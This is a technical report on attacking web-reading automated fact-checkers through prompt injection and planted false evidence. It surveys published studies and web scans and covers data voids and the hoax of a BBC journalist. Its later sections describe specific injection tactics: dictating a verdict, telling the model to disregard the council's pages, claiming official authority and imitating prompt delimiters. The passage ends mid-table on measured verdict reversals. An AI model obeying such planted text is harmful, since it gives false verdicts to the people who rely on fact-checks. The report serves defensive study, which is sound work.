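# Prompt injection through web content against fact-checkers that retrieve evidence

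## How a web-reading fact-checker reaches a verdict

An automated fact-checker is a program that takes a claim, looks for evidence and returns a verdict on whether the claim is true. In this report, "fact-checker" alone means the program, and people who do this work are called "human fact-checkers". The verdict is usually one of four labels: Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Evidence or Conflicting Evidence. It comes with a justification, the written reasons for the label. Most recent fact-checkers use a large language model to read the evidence and judge the claim. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many of these fact-checkers search the open web for evidence.

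Anyone who controls a web page that the fact-checker reads can try to change its verdict, either with instructions addressed to the model or with false evidence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language models as tools for producing misinformation, as tools for detecting it and as weak points in the systems that detect it. Relatively little of the research it counts treats the model as a weak point, though the amount has clearly risen recently.

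In the basic design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever selects documents from a collection, a program adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. The model can then draw on facts newer or more specialised than its training data. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to attack such systems, notes that fact-checking is one of the central uses of RAG.

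### From claim to verdict

In an invented example, a fact-checker assesses the claim "The Harwick footbridge was closed because of cracks". The council actually closed the bridge for repainting, so the correct verdict is Refuted.

The person who submits the claim controls its wording. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that this wording can itself be hostile, but that is a different attack and needs no control over any web page. Some fact-checkers first look for an existing answer. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes one such system, also called ClaimCheck, in enough detail to serve as a guide here. The system first searches the web for the claim and accepts articles only from a fixed list of 17 outlets such as AFP, Full Fact and Snopes. Those outlets control the text that enters this way, and a stranger would find it hard to add any. No such article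 exists for Harwick.

The model then splits the claim into sub-questions. For Harwick these might be whether the footbridge is closed, what reason the council gave, and whether any inspection found cracks. So far the model has read only the claim and the instructions from the operator, meaning whoever runs the fact-checker. Next it turns each sub-question into a short search query, because full questions make long queries that retrieve poorly. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on two fact-checkers, InFact and DEFAME. InFact won a 2024 fact-checking competition using an explicit list of sub-questions. DEFAME instead revises its searches as evidence comes in, so words from an early page can shape a later query.

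Once the queries are ready, the fact-checker fetches pages. ClaimCheck, for example, sends each query to Google and takes the top five results. The search engine ranks the results, but the text comes from each site's owner and from anyone who can post a comment or edit an entry there. Many experiments use a stored collection instead of the live web. The AVeriTeC benchmark contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and provides roughly a thousand pieces of evidence per claim, gathered through web searches.

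A page arrives as HTML, the code from which a browser builds what a visitor sees. It contains menus, scripts, comments and styling as well as the article, and a program has to turn it into plain text. ClaimCheck uses an extraction library called Trafilatura. Operators can choose how to do this conversion, and their choice affects how much of a stranger's text reaches the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes experiments on the same pages in several forms, from heavily simplified text to nearly raw retrieved material. The visible page doesn't reliably show what the model receives. When Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions that the user could not see on the page still affected the model.

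Most systems now cut the text into passages of perhaps a few dozen words and rank them. The retriever converts the query and every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and keeps the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In the set-up that He and colleagues used, DEFAME and InFact keep the nearest five. Whoever writes a page controls its passages and so, indirectly, their rank. The ranking measures how closely a passage resembles the query, and a false passage about the Harwick footbridge can resemble it as closely as a true one.

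ClaimCheck instead gives the model whole pages, one at a time. For each page, the model either answers the sub-question, sets the page aside as highly relevant, or rejects it. The system moves on once a page completely answers the sub-question. This saves computing time, but one page near the top of the results can settle a sub-question before the model has processed the others.

The program then builds the model's input by joining the operator's instructions, the claim, and the passages or the answers drawn from them into one text. The evidence set is all the passages the model receives when it judges one claim or sub-question. The operator writes the instructions, but strangers may well have written most of the other text. ClaimCheck cuts off any evidence that exceeds the model's maximum input length, so text past that point has no effect on the verdict.

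Finally, the model writes the verdict and the justification together. It draws its reasons from the pages, so the organisation that publishes the fact-check can end up repeating a stranger's sentence, reworded, under its own name. Verdicts can also be wrong without an attacker. On 500 AVeriTeC claims, ClaimCheck gave the right label 62.6% of the time, against 75.2% for the best system in the same comparison. Having evidence does not necessarily improve accuracy. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, scored 53.2% with no evidence and 39.6% when Putta and colleagues used it for the verdict step inside ClaimCheck. These are small or ageing models, and current ones may well do better, but an operator needs to know a system's ordinary error rate before blaming a wrong verdict on a hostile page.

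For the Harwick claim, searching and ranking produce an evidence set of ten passages, none of them hostile. Six refute the claim: the council's closure notice, the minutes of the meeting that approved the work, the painting contractor's project page, two local news reports and an inspection summary that records a sound deck. Two support it: a forum post by a resident who noticed lines in the old paint and a blog entry that repeats the post. Two are irrelevant: a bus company's diversion notice and a page about the bridge's history. On this evidence, the fact-checker returns Refuted.

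### One sequence of tokens

It is natural to suppose that the model treats the operator's instructions as orders and the ten passages as material to examine. The operator certainly intends this. But software first converts the whole input into tokens, words or fragments of words that each have a number, and the model receives them as a single sequence. From that sequence it computes a probability for every possible next token,

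p(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n),

picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Suppose the operator's instructions fill tokens 1 to 200 and the council's closure notice fills tokens 201 to 260. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or what authority the writer had. Whatever difference the model makes between an order and a quotation, it has to infer from the text.

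David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a careless program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, the visitor can smuggle in commands of their own. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no separate channel for data, which is also why escaping, the usual way of making outside text harmless in other software, does not work here. Developers can mark off the web text, or train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but in David C's view they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and the problem may never go away entirely.

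On 12 September 2022, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* for a trick that Riley Goodside had shown publicly the day before, though the phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text containing a command, and the model followed the command instead of translating it. Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, having noticed that developers built their prompts by joining strings together. In those examples, the user was the attacker. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who never touches the application leaves text where it is likely to retrieve it, and the victim is an ordinary user asking an ordinary question.

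### Instructions and data

An attacker can plant information on a web page as well as commands. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) sorts attacks by whether the hostile text comes from the user or a retrieved document, and by whether it gives instructions or supplies information. The table follows this scheme and uses the Harwick claim as the example where the text comes from a web page.

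| | Direct: from the user | Indirect: from a retrieved page |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to abandon its task | Indirect prompt injection: a page about the bridge includes a line, addressed to AI systems, on which verdict to give |
| Malicious data | Persuasive adversarial prompts: a user talks the model into something with a story or an argument | Attack by content: a page about the bridge includes the false statement that an engineer found cracks in the deck |

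The text in the upper right cell is a planted instruction, and the text in the lower right cell is fabricated evidence. The difference matters a great deal for defence because a person or program can look for commands, which are out of place in a page about a bridge. The sentence about the engineer is false but contains no command, and Schlichtkrull argues from earlier research on misinformation that wording alone generally does not separate false claims from true ones. In his own experiment, most of the misleading documents got past every model he tried, which is consistent with that argument.

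Fabricated evidence is also the harder problem because even a model that never obeyed instructions in a web page would have to let web pages change its verdict on the Harwick footbridge, since that is why it retrieves them. Schlichtkrull argues that openness to persuasion is useful in software agents generally, and that the difficulty is knowing what not to be persuaded by. He recommends automated fact-checking as the remedy. This is reasonable, but it partly moves the problem to the fact-checker, and he concedes that attackers might plant false material in the sources it relies on.

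Researchers use the terms for these attacks inconsistently. Some reserve "indirect prompt injection" for planted instructions. Wu and colleagues apply it to their own attack, although their rules forbid the attacker to write instructions and the passages contain only misleading evidence. "Knowledge poisoning" or "corpus poisoning" usually means adding fabricated evidence to a collection, but some papers also use these terms for planted instructions.

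### What an attack must achieve

Whichever kind of text the attacker chooses, two things have to happen. The fact-checker must retrieve the page, so that at least one hostile passage enters the evidence set, and that passage must then move the verdict. For any one claim the chance of success is therefore a product:

P(attack succeeds) = P(hostile passage retrieved) × P(verdict moves, given that it was retrieved).

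If a hostile page has a 50% chance of being retrieved and a 40% chance of succeeding once retrieved, the attack works on 20% of claims. A defence can lower either probability, and an attacker who raises one may lower the other. Retrievers select text that resembles the query, and a command addressed to a model doesn't much resemble a question about a footbridge. He and colleagues cite this as a reason planted instructions work poorly against systems that retrieve by meaning.

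The Harwick evidence set has room for ten passages, so each hostile passage that gets in pushes a clean one out. One hostile passage would leave six passages against the claim and three for it if it displaced the bus notice, or five against and three for if it displaced a news report. Even if every hostile passage displaced a refuting one, the attacker would need three of them to win a simple count, by five to three. But a language model weighs passages rather than counting them, in a way that nobody has fully described, and one detailed, confident passage may outweigh several vague ones. Wu and colleagues built their attack around this possibility, aiming to make one hostile passage override four others.

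An attacker may want the fact-checker to endorse a false claim, which for Harwick means changing Refuted to Supported, or to discredit a true one, for instance by returning Refuted for "The Harwick footbridge was closed for repainting". He and colleagues study both aims. An undecided verdict, Not Enough Evidence or Conflicting Evidence, may also satisfy an attacker, since an organisation that cannot reach a conclusion will probably not publish a correction. Greshake and colleagues describe a broader form of this aim, borrowed from conventional computer security, in which planted text makes the application useless to the people who depend on it. Wu and colleagues add that the false verdict should come with a convincing justification, because editors can more easily catch a wrong label when the reasons given for it are muddled.

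Most experiments assume an attacker who can add text to what the fact-checker searches but cannot alter the retriever or the model. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems that read social media and other public pages, the attacker controls some of the pages the retriever takes in, and the system passes the top five results to a single model. Wu and colleagues give their attacker no access to the target but allow practice on a stand-in fact-checker. He and colleagues allow more access. Their attacker knows nothing about the target's internal design but can submit the claim beforehand and read the verdict and justification, as anyone could with a fact-checker that answers questions online.

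Researchers disagree about whether an outsider can realistically add text to the evidence. Ou and colleagues consider this an unrealistic assumption for systems that search the open web, so they study hostile claims instead. He and colleagues in effect reply that AVeriTeC's evidence comes from 397,491 sources, including sites where any user can post. Both points are reasonable, because posting a page is easy but getting a search engine to return it for the right query may not be. Wu and colleagues and He and colleagues put their passages straight into a stored collection, so their success rates apply to an attacker who has already got text into the collection.

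### Measuring success

He and colleagues define three measures that recur in this research. The attack success rate is the share of attacked claims that are judged Supported when the correct verdict is Refuted, or vice versa. The system fail rate is the share of attacked claims that receive any wrong verdict, including Not Enough Evidence and Conflicting Evidence, so it can never be lower than the attack success rate. The malicious share of retrieved evidence is the proportion of retrieved passages that are hostile. He and colleagues call this the successful injection rate, which is misleading because a hostile passage counts towards it whether or not it has any effect.

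If an attack on the Harwick claim produces a verdict of Supported, it counts towards both the attack success rate and the system fail rate. If it produces Not Enough Evidence, it counts only towards the system fail rate. The second result counts as a failure in the attack success rate, even though an attacker who only wanted to prevent a correction would have fully succeeded. Wu and colleagues also count only reversals, so their main figures leave out such cases.

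A result from He and colleagues shows why a reader needs all three numbers. They attacked DEFAME on 269 claims it had previously judged correctly, adding hostile passages for each claim equal in number to 1% of the clean ones. Their method, Fact2Fiction, made hostile passages 64.8% of what the system retrieved. The attack success rate was 42.4% and the system fail rate 55.8%, so about 13 claims in every hundred ended with a wrong verdict that was not a reversal. An earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, took up almost the same share of the retrieved evidence, 65.6%, but reversed only 33.5% of verdicts, so the difference lay in what the passages said. The models in this experiment ran at a setting that makes their answers vary from run to run, so some verdicts might have changed without any attack. Wu and colleagues set that variation to zero for the model they attacked.

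A fourth figure, the poisoning rate, measures the attacker's effort, but studies use such different denominators that their rates are not comparable. The rate reported by He and colleagues is the number of hostile passages divided by the number of clean passages stored for that one claim. There are 823 clean passages on average, so a rate of 1% means about eight hostile ones. Wu and colleagues divide by every passage in the database and report a rate of 0.93 in a million, although they added between one and five passages per claim and the search returned only five or ten. One hostile passage among five retrieved is a fifth of the evidence, regardless of the database's size.

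## How hostile pages reach the evidence, and how common they are

A fact-checker's exposure depends on how easily strangers can get text into its search results and how many people are trying to do so. Researchers have measured both, but they have measured the second only for planted instructions.

### Routes into the evidence

The simplest route is to create a new website and submit it to a search engine. Anyone can open a free hosting account in minutes, but a search engine has to find the page before a fact-checker can. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, placed false pages on several kinds of site to test whether AI search tools would use them. Pages on a new site that they left search engines to discover unaided never appeared in an answer. When they submitted similar sites to Google by hand, Google indexed the pages within 48 hours, and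 some of them did appear in answers.

An attacker can skip this step by writing on a site that search engines already visit, such as a forum, a comment section, a wiki or a job board. The Harwick evidence set includes a forum post by a resident who noticed lines in the old paint. If an attacker replied that an engineer had confirmed cracks, the reply would appear on a page that the fact-checker already fetches. The attacker would still need the fact-checker to select the new passage, but would not need to raise a page's search ranking.

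Few people seem to plant instructions in comments so far. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* sorts planted instructions by who added them, using a large sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Site operators added 80.6% of the instructions. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job adverts, and only 1.8% (220 cases) were in comments, forum posts or similar content. Those 220 cases came from 81 sites, though, while the platform material came from 25. The archive largely misses social media and other sites that require a login, so the true share in comments and posts is probably higher.

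An attacker can also exploit the reputation of an established site. When an owner lets a domain name lapse, someone else can buy it, and other sites may still link to it. Google's spam policies give examples such as casino content on a former elementary school's site and medical products sold on a former medical charity's site. Placing an article on a respected site works similarly, because Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. Google can penalise this when the article is there mainly to exploit the host's ranking. But the rule exempts forums and press-release services, and in the European Economic Area Google may rank such pages separately from their host but does not apply the penalty. An operator who keeps a list of trusted domains therefore has to keep it up to date, because a domain can change hands and a trusted site can carry text that its owner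 did not write.

Hacking is a more serious version of the same problem. An intruder on the council's website can add a page or insert a sentence into the closure notice, so the false evidence comes from the most authoritative source on the bridge. Hackers often hide such changes by cloaking, which means showing search engines one version of a page and human visitors another. An editor who follows the link in a justification may therefore not see the change. If the operator has saved the exact text that the program fetched, the editor can at least see what went wrong.

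Other pages are designed to rank well in search results. This is called search engine optimisation or, more recently, generative engine optimisation when it targets AI answers. Much of it is legitimate, but Google's rules forbid unnatural repetition of keywords, buying links, mass-producing pages of little value and attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. Google may lower the ranking of sites that break these rules or remove them from its results. A fact-checker that queries Google benefits from this enforcement, while one that uses another search provider or crawls the web itself has only the spam controls that the provider or operator applies.

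### Ranking by words and by meaning

On the open web, a hostile passage usually has to rank high in both the search engine's results and the retriever's, and both rankings rely heavily on how well the text matches the query.

The older method compares words. In a simple version,

score(page) = sum of log₁₀(N / n) over the query words that appear on the page,

where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for most. Suppose a collection has a million pages, with "Harwick" on 100 of them and "footbridge" and "cracks" on 10,000 each. The three words are worth 4, 2 and 2. For the query "Harwick footbridge cracks", a page which claims that engineers found cracks scores 8, while the council's notice, which mentions only repainting, scores 6. The formulas in real use, such as BM25, also reward repetition up to a point and adjust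 for the length of the text, but they keep this basic behaviour.

The false page ranks highest here because the fact-checker built its query from the claim, so the query contains the claim's false detail. An inspection summary stating that there were no cracks would help, since it would also score 8, but often nobody has written down that a false event did not happen.

The newer method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning. If q is the embedding of the query and p that of the passage, a common measure is

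similarity = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖).

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. A value near 1 means the texts are close in meaning. A passage about "fissures in the deck" can now match a query about cracks without using that word, so an attacker doesn't need to guess the exact wording. Embeddings can even place "engineers found cracks" close to "engineers found no cracks".

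Under either method, an attacker who knows the claim can write a passage that resembles the likely query. Attackers often know the claim because they invented it. The queries are harder to predict when the fact-checker splits the claim into sub-questions, unless its published justification reveals those sub-questions.

Search engines also weigh other things, such as links from other sites and the record of the domain. Guerra and colleagues examined which features of a page correlate with retrieval by ChatGPT, using 282 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that lists the pages relevant to each question. Relevant pages that contained statistics had about twice the odds of retrieval of those that did not, and pages stuffed with keywords had about a third the odds of those that were not. These are correlations, and pages with statistics may have answered those questions better. When Guerra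 and colleagues built such features into 46 of their own false pages and left them out of 10 others, they found no detectable difference in success and could rule out a doubling of the odds. Where a page was placed mattered much more than these features.

### Data voids

A mediocre page can rank first if it has almost no competition. This happens in a data void, a topic on which little or no reliable material exists. Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in ordinary web search in 2019 and identified five ways they arise or are created. A void can form when news breaks before reliable reports appear, or when someone coins a term and publishes the only pages that use it. It can also form when reliable authors stop writing about an outdated term that people still search for, or when a familiar concept gets an unfamiliar name, so that searches miss the established pages. Finally, a question's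 premise can be so strange or offensive that no reliable source has addressed it.

The Harwick claim has only ten passages of evidence. It might have had none on the evening of the closure, before the council posted its notice.

Guerra and colleagues based an experiment on these five types. They invented 56 false narratives across business, health, law, politics and technology, including a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Before publishing anything, they checked that ChatGPT found little or nothing on each topic, though they allowed for renamed concepts, since some material on the original concept was bound to turn up. For each topic, they put a single page of 700 to 1,000 words online, containing fabricated evidence but no planted instructions. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every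 topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 responses.

The false page appeared in 31% of them. The table gives the share for each model and each kind of site.

| Site that hosted the false page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain more than six years old (20 pages) | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google (21 pages) | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted (15 pages) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

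The old domain had a large effect on Gemini's search but none on ChatGPT's. Each topic had only one kind of site, so part of the difference between rows may come from the topics, although the researchers tried to adjust for this in their statistical model. After that adjustment, about 37% of the remaining variation still came from unexplained differences between topics.

Guerra and colleagues counted a page as having "appeared" if the response cited it, used its content or merely listed its address, so an answer that cited the page in order to doubt it also counted as a success for the attacker. The figure is therefore close to the probability of retrieval, and is weaker evidence about the other part of an attack, whether the page changes the verdict. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a false page, 40 hedged or warned the user. The other 109, about 22% of all the responses in the study,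 passed the content on without expressing doubt.

The odds of success varied clearly with the type of void. Breaking-news topics had 3.6 times the average odds, while loaded questions had 0.3 times, possibly because strange premises make models more cautious. One news topic concerned the Epstein case, which already had enormous coverage, and its page surfaced in only one of nine responses. This single example is consistent with the idea that plentiful coverage protects a topic. The breaking-news result is the worrying one for fact-checkers because false claims often circulate in the first hours after an event, when there is the least evidence to check them against.

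Sceptical questions did little to prevent retrieval of the false pages, but they did make warnings more common, with 18 in 44 responses compared with 8 in 50 for neutral questions. This may help fact-checkers, because an operator can tell the model to doubt every claim. The researchers also added two key phrases from each false page to the neutral questions. Success rose for all three models, but only by three to six responses out of 56. This is weak evidence by itself, but the word-matching formula predicts an increase, and a fact-checker's queries normally contain phrases from the claim.

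The 31% does not directly measure a fact-checker's exposure, because the products tested were general chat assistants answering open questions and Guerra and colleagues created every void on purpose. Their results show the risk once a claim falls into a void, but not how many claims do. An operator can estimate how many by sampling past claims and counting the unrelated sites that supplied evidence for each. Claims that rest on one or two sites are exposed. In one respect the 31% is a lower bound, since an attacker could publish several pages that appear to confirm one another.

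### Counting planted instructions

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* provides the most careful count of planted instructions so far. It covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). A program searched for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions and found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After a partly manual review, 12,075 planted instructions remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

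That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The researchers also report larger totals, about 15,400 instructions on 11,700 pages, which include results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines. They searched those services specifically for phrases typical of planted instructions, so the extra cases help to describe such instructions but cannot be used to calculate how common they are.

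The rate allows a rough estimate of background exposure. If a fact-checker reads n pages for a claim and a share r of pages contain planted instructions, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With 50 pages per claim and r at 8 in a million, this comes to 0.04%, or one claim in 2,500. The calculation treats search results as a random sample of the web, which they are not. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and more frequent on sites ranked below 100,000th. Job listings, shopping and web hosting were among the topics with higher rates. More importantly, someone who attacks the Harwick claim will put a page where a search about Harwick will find it, so the 0.04% covers only planted instructions that a fact-checker meets by accident.

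Many of these would never reach the model. About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser does not display. HTTP headers, the lines that a server sends ahead of the page, held 7,887, over half of the total, and a fact-checker that extracts the article text discards them. Others were in code comments, descriptive data for search engines and page metadata. The remaining 4,608 were in the ordinary elements that make up a page's content. In January 2026 the researchers loaded the pages that held these and found 236 instructions that a visitor could see and 2,703 that styling had concealed, for instance by matching the colour of the text to the background. Most of the rest had disappeared by then.

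The purposes of these instructions matter more to a fact-checker than their total number. The researchers labeled all 15,387 instructions by apparent purpose and gave some more than one label, so the rows in this table add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Orders to produce random or endless output |
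| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Orders not to reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Requests for a telltale word in a form or reply |
| Override with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 | Orders to drop the current task for another |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Orders to promote a product, praise it or cite a source |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 | Requests for the operator's hidden instructions |

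None of these categories consists of instructions to call a claim true or false. The closest is reputation manipulation, which makes up about 10% of the instructions. Most of it concerns products and reviews, and a fact-checker would meet it mainly in claims about companies. The part most relevant to fact-checking is a set of 542 instructions to cite a particular source. All but one came from a single host and have the same wording, in which the page is called the authoritative source on its subject and the model is told to distrust every other source. Such an instruction could distort a verdict, because a verdict depends on weighing sources against one another. In all, about 1,500 known instructions, on 1,257 pages, could conceivably affect a factual judgement. Even if all those pages had come from the Common Crawl sample, they would make up roughly one page in a million.

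Disruptive instructions could matter in a different way, because a model that obeyed one would produce nonsense instead of a verdict. Most seem to be meant for data-collecting crawlers, though, so they would affect a fact-checker only by accident.

Planted instructions also tend to stay online. Of the affected pages with an older copy in the Internet Archive, 93% already contained instructions three months earlier and 66% a year earlier. Just 54 templates account for 95% of all cases. An operator can therefore expect simple methods to catch much of what is already on the web, but these figures are little evidence that the same methods would catch an attacker who writes something new.

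Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl in a similar way. It used a program to find common phrases and its Gemini model to check whether the text was out of place on its page, and then people reviewed the results. They found pranks (such as telling the assistant to change its tone), well-meant guidance on how to summarise the page, attempts by businesses to get recommended, and measures to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Malicious examples, which tried to steal data or delete files, were few and crude, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced techniques that security researchers have published. The number of malicious examples grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that is only three months, and Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands.

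Both scans therefore found mostly clumsy instructions with little connection to factual claims. They also have large gaps, several of them where fact-checkers are most exposed. Common Crawl contains almost no social media, which Google has left for a separate study. Searching for known phrases misses instructions that are unusually worded, disguised or inside images, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* notes that its list would also miss other languages. A site can also serve its instructions only to particular AI systems, in which case an archive stores the harmless version.

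The biggest gap is fabricated evidence. Neither scan was designed to count it, and it has no telltale phrase to search for. The low rates therefore apply only to planted instructions. No comparable figures exist for pages with fabricated evidence, which can look exactly like genuine ones.

### False pages and deployed tools

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues successfully attacked the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser with instructions planted in hidden text. More recent tests have misled deployed AI search tools with only a false page.

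In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He cited a South Dakota contest that never took place and put himself first. The article contained false information but no instructions to a model. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then presented him as the champion to anyone who asked. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says this took less than 24 hours.

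The details resemble the experiment by Guerra and colleagues. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the search trend for the topic was a flat line, so Germain's page had almost no competition. Futurism adds that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled and that the other chatbots sometimes said the page might be a joke. Germain then added a sentence saying it was not satire, after which those chatbots seemed to treat the page as serious. That sentence is information rather than an instruction, but it exposed a weakness relevant to fact-checking, since the tools apparently accepted a page's own assurance that it was reliable.

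A rival attempt by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider failed. She published an article about a later contest that put her first, but the AI tool that Germain recalls her testing kept naming him. Germain thinks this happened because more pages carried his story by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say that it was false. Nobody has tested this explanation. If he is right, human fact-checkers face a problem, because a debunking repeats the falsehood and can add to its apparent support in a system that doesn't distinguish between repeating a claim and endorsing it.

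Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew of the problem and were working on it. He had published a second hoax, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of the search results, still presented his invented officers as real. According to PPC Land (2026), Google amended its spam policies on 15 May to state that they cover AI answers in Search. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change with the BBC's findings, but Google says it only clarified rules it already enforced. The clearer rule gives Google firmer grounds to act against such pages, but it doesn't show that the tools have stopped presenting the pages' claims as fact.

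Companies use the same method to promote real products and services. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, showed the BBC that Google's AI results on the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey drew on promotional material, Futurism reports. In the Scientific American interview, Germain describes AI answers that repeated a company's fake study of its own medical product. Like the hot-dog example, these cases involve fabricated or slanted evidence, but they are closer to a fact-checker's work because people submit claims such as "clinical studies show that product X works" for checking.

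State-linked sites have attracted more alarm, but a 2025 study of several popular chatbots by Alyukov and colleagues, cited by Guerra and colleagues, connects the chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites with data voids, meaning that the sites turned up because little else matched the question. The alarm usually rests on a different theory, that governments flood the web with pages so that chatbots will absorb them. Here too, the problem is false content, and no planted instructions are needed. Blocking the sites would make sense if flooding were the cause, but if data voids are the cause, another site can fill the same gap, and the fact-checker does better to detect how little evidence it has and return Not Enough Evidence.

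## Instructions planted in web pages

Hardly any of the planted instructions that researchers have found on the web concern factual claims, but someone who cares about a particular claim can write an instruction for it. Whether the instruction works depends on how far it can push the model toward a verdict that the other passages contradict.

Developers train language models to carry out requests that appear in their input. The operator's request and the web pages reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so a request inside a page can have some of the same effect and make the label it names more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean Harwick evidence makes Refuted 19 times as likely as Supported, and ignore the other two labels. As a rough model, an instruction to return Supported divides those odds by a factor k:

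odds of Refuted after = odds of Refuted before / k.

If k is 7, the odds of Refuted fall from 19 to about 2.7, which still gives it a probability of 73%. A fact-checker that always takes the most likely label would return the right verdict, while one that picks labels at random according to their probabilities would return Supported in about 27% of runs. With more evenly balanced evidence and starting odds of 1.5, the same instruction would give Supported a probability of 82%. An instruction can therefore reverse verdicts on contested claims without changing those on clear ones. In practice, k varies with the wording, the rest of the input and the model's training, and it would be 1 for a model that ignored planted instructions completely.

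### What the instruction targets

Suppose the attacker runs the blog in the Harwick evidence set, which repeats the forum post about lines in the old paint. The blog already supports the claim, so adding an instruction to it leaves the evidence at six passages against two. Any change in the verdict therefore comes from the instruction.

The simplest planted instruction dictates a verdict. For example, the blog would include a line telling any AI system that assesses the closure claim to label it Supported. This is easy to spot in a log of the retrieved passages, because ordinary writing about a bridge doesn't mention AI systems or verdict labels. It may also show in the justification, because the instruction gives no reasons for the label and the model has to find them in evidence that mostly contradicts it. A Supported verdict above a paragraph about repainting is a strong sign that something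 has gone wrong.

An attacker can instead target the competing evidence by planting a line that says the council's pages are out of date and tells the model to disregard them. If the model complied, it would discount several of the refuting passages, and its justification would omit the council's notice or dismiss it for a reason found only on the blog. This is harder to guard against than a plain command because part of the line is a claim about evidence, and genuine pages contain such claims too, as when a newspaper corrects an earlier report.

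The blog might also include a statement that it is the official record of the bridge and a request that AI systems treat it that way. Germain's statement that his hot-dog article was not satire seemed to have a similar effect, though it included no request. In a justification, the sign is a description that doesn't match the source, such as "official records" with a link to a personal blog. An editor can check this quickly if the log stores the web address with each passage. The 541 near-identical instructions that researchers found on a single host combine such claims of authority with distrust of every other source.

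Other instructions imitate the fact-checker's input. The program that builds the input usually separates its parts with headings or special marks, and a page can copy these so that the evidence appears to end and new orders from the operator appear to follow. A page can also imitate the output by including what looks like a finished assessment of the closure claim, and the model may continue as if the matter were settled. The attacker has to know or guess the format, which is easier when the developers have published their code. Comparing the number of headings and marks in the logged input with the number the program inserted exposes exact copies, but not loose imitations. A justification that repeats a page's wording almost exactly is a weaker sign of an attack, because models also copy from genuine pages.

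Finally, an instruction can act before the judging step. Many fact-checkers first have a model summarise pages or answer sub-questions, then judge the claim from the results. A line on the blog could instruct the summarising model to report that an inspection had confirmed cracks. The judging step would then receive a false sentence with no instruction in it, and the justification would read normally. If the model summarised several pages together, the line could also make it leave out the council's notice. Only a log that keeps the original passages with the summaries would show where the change came from.

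Most instructions already on the web are cruder than this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* classifies them by technique and finds that 99% tell the model to abandon its current task, while 43% add language meant to free it from its rules. A fact-checker that followed one would often produce something other than a verdict, such as a string of random numbers. A program that accepts only the four labels would reject such output.

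### Measured effect on verdicts

Wu and colleagues tested planted instructions as a comparison for their own attack, which uses fabricated evidence. They took 100 claims from each of four datasets, half judged Supported and half Refuted on clean evidence. For each claim, they added one to five instructions calling for the opposite verdict, and the fact-checker retrieved ten passages. They put the text of the claim before each instruction because the retriever would rarely have selected the instruction otherwise. The table gives the percentage of verdicts reversed by one instruction and by five.

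| Model | General claims (FEVER) | Health (HealthVer) | Science (SciFact) | Climate (Climate-FEVER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39, then 14 | 31, then 32 | 40, then 19 | 50, then 36 |
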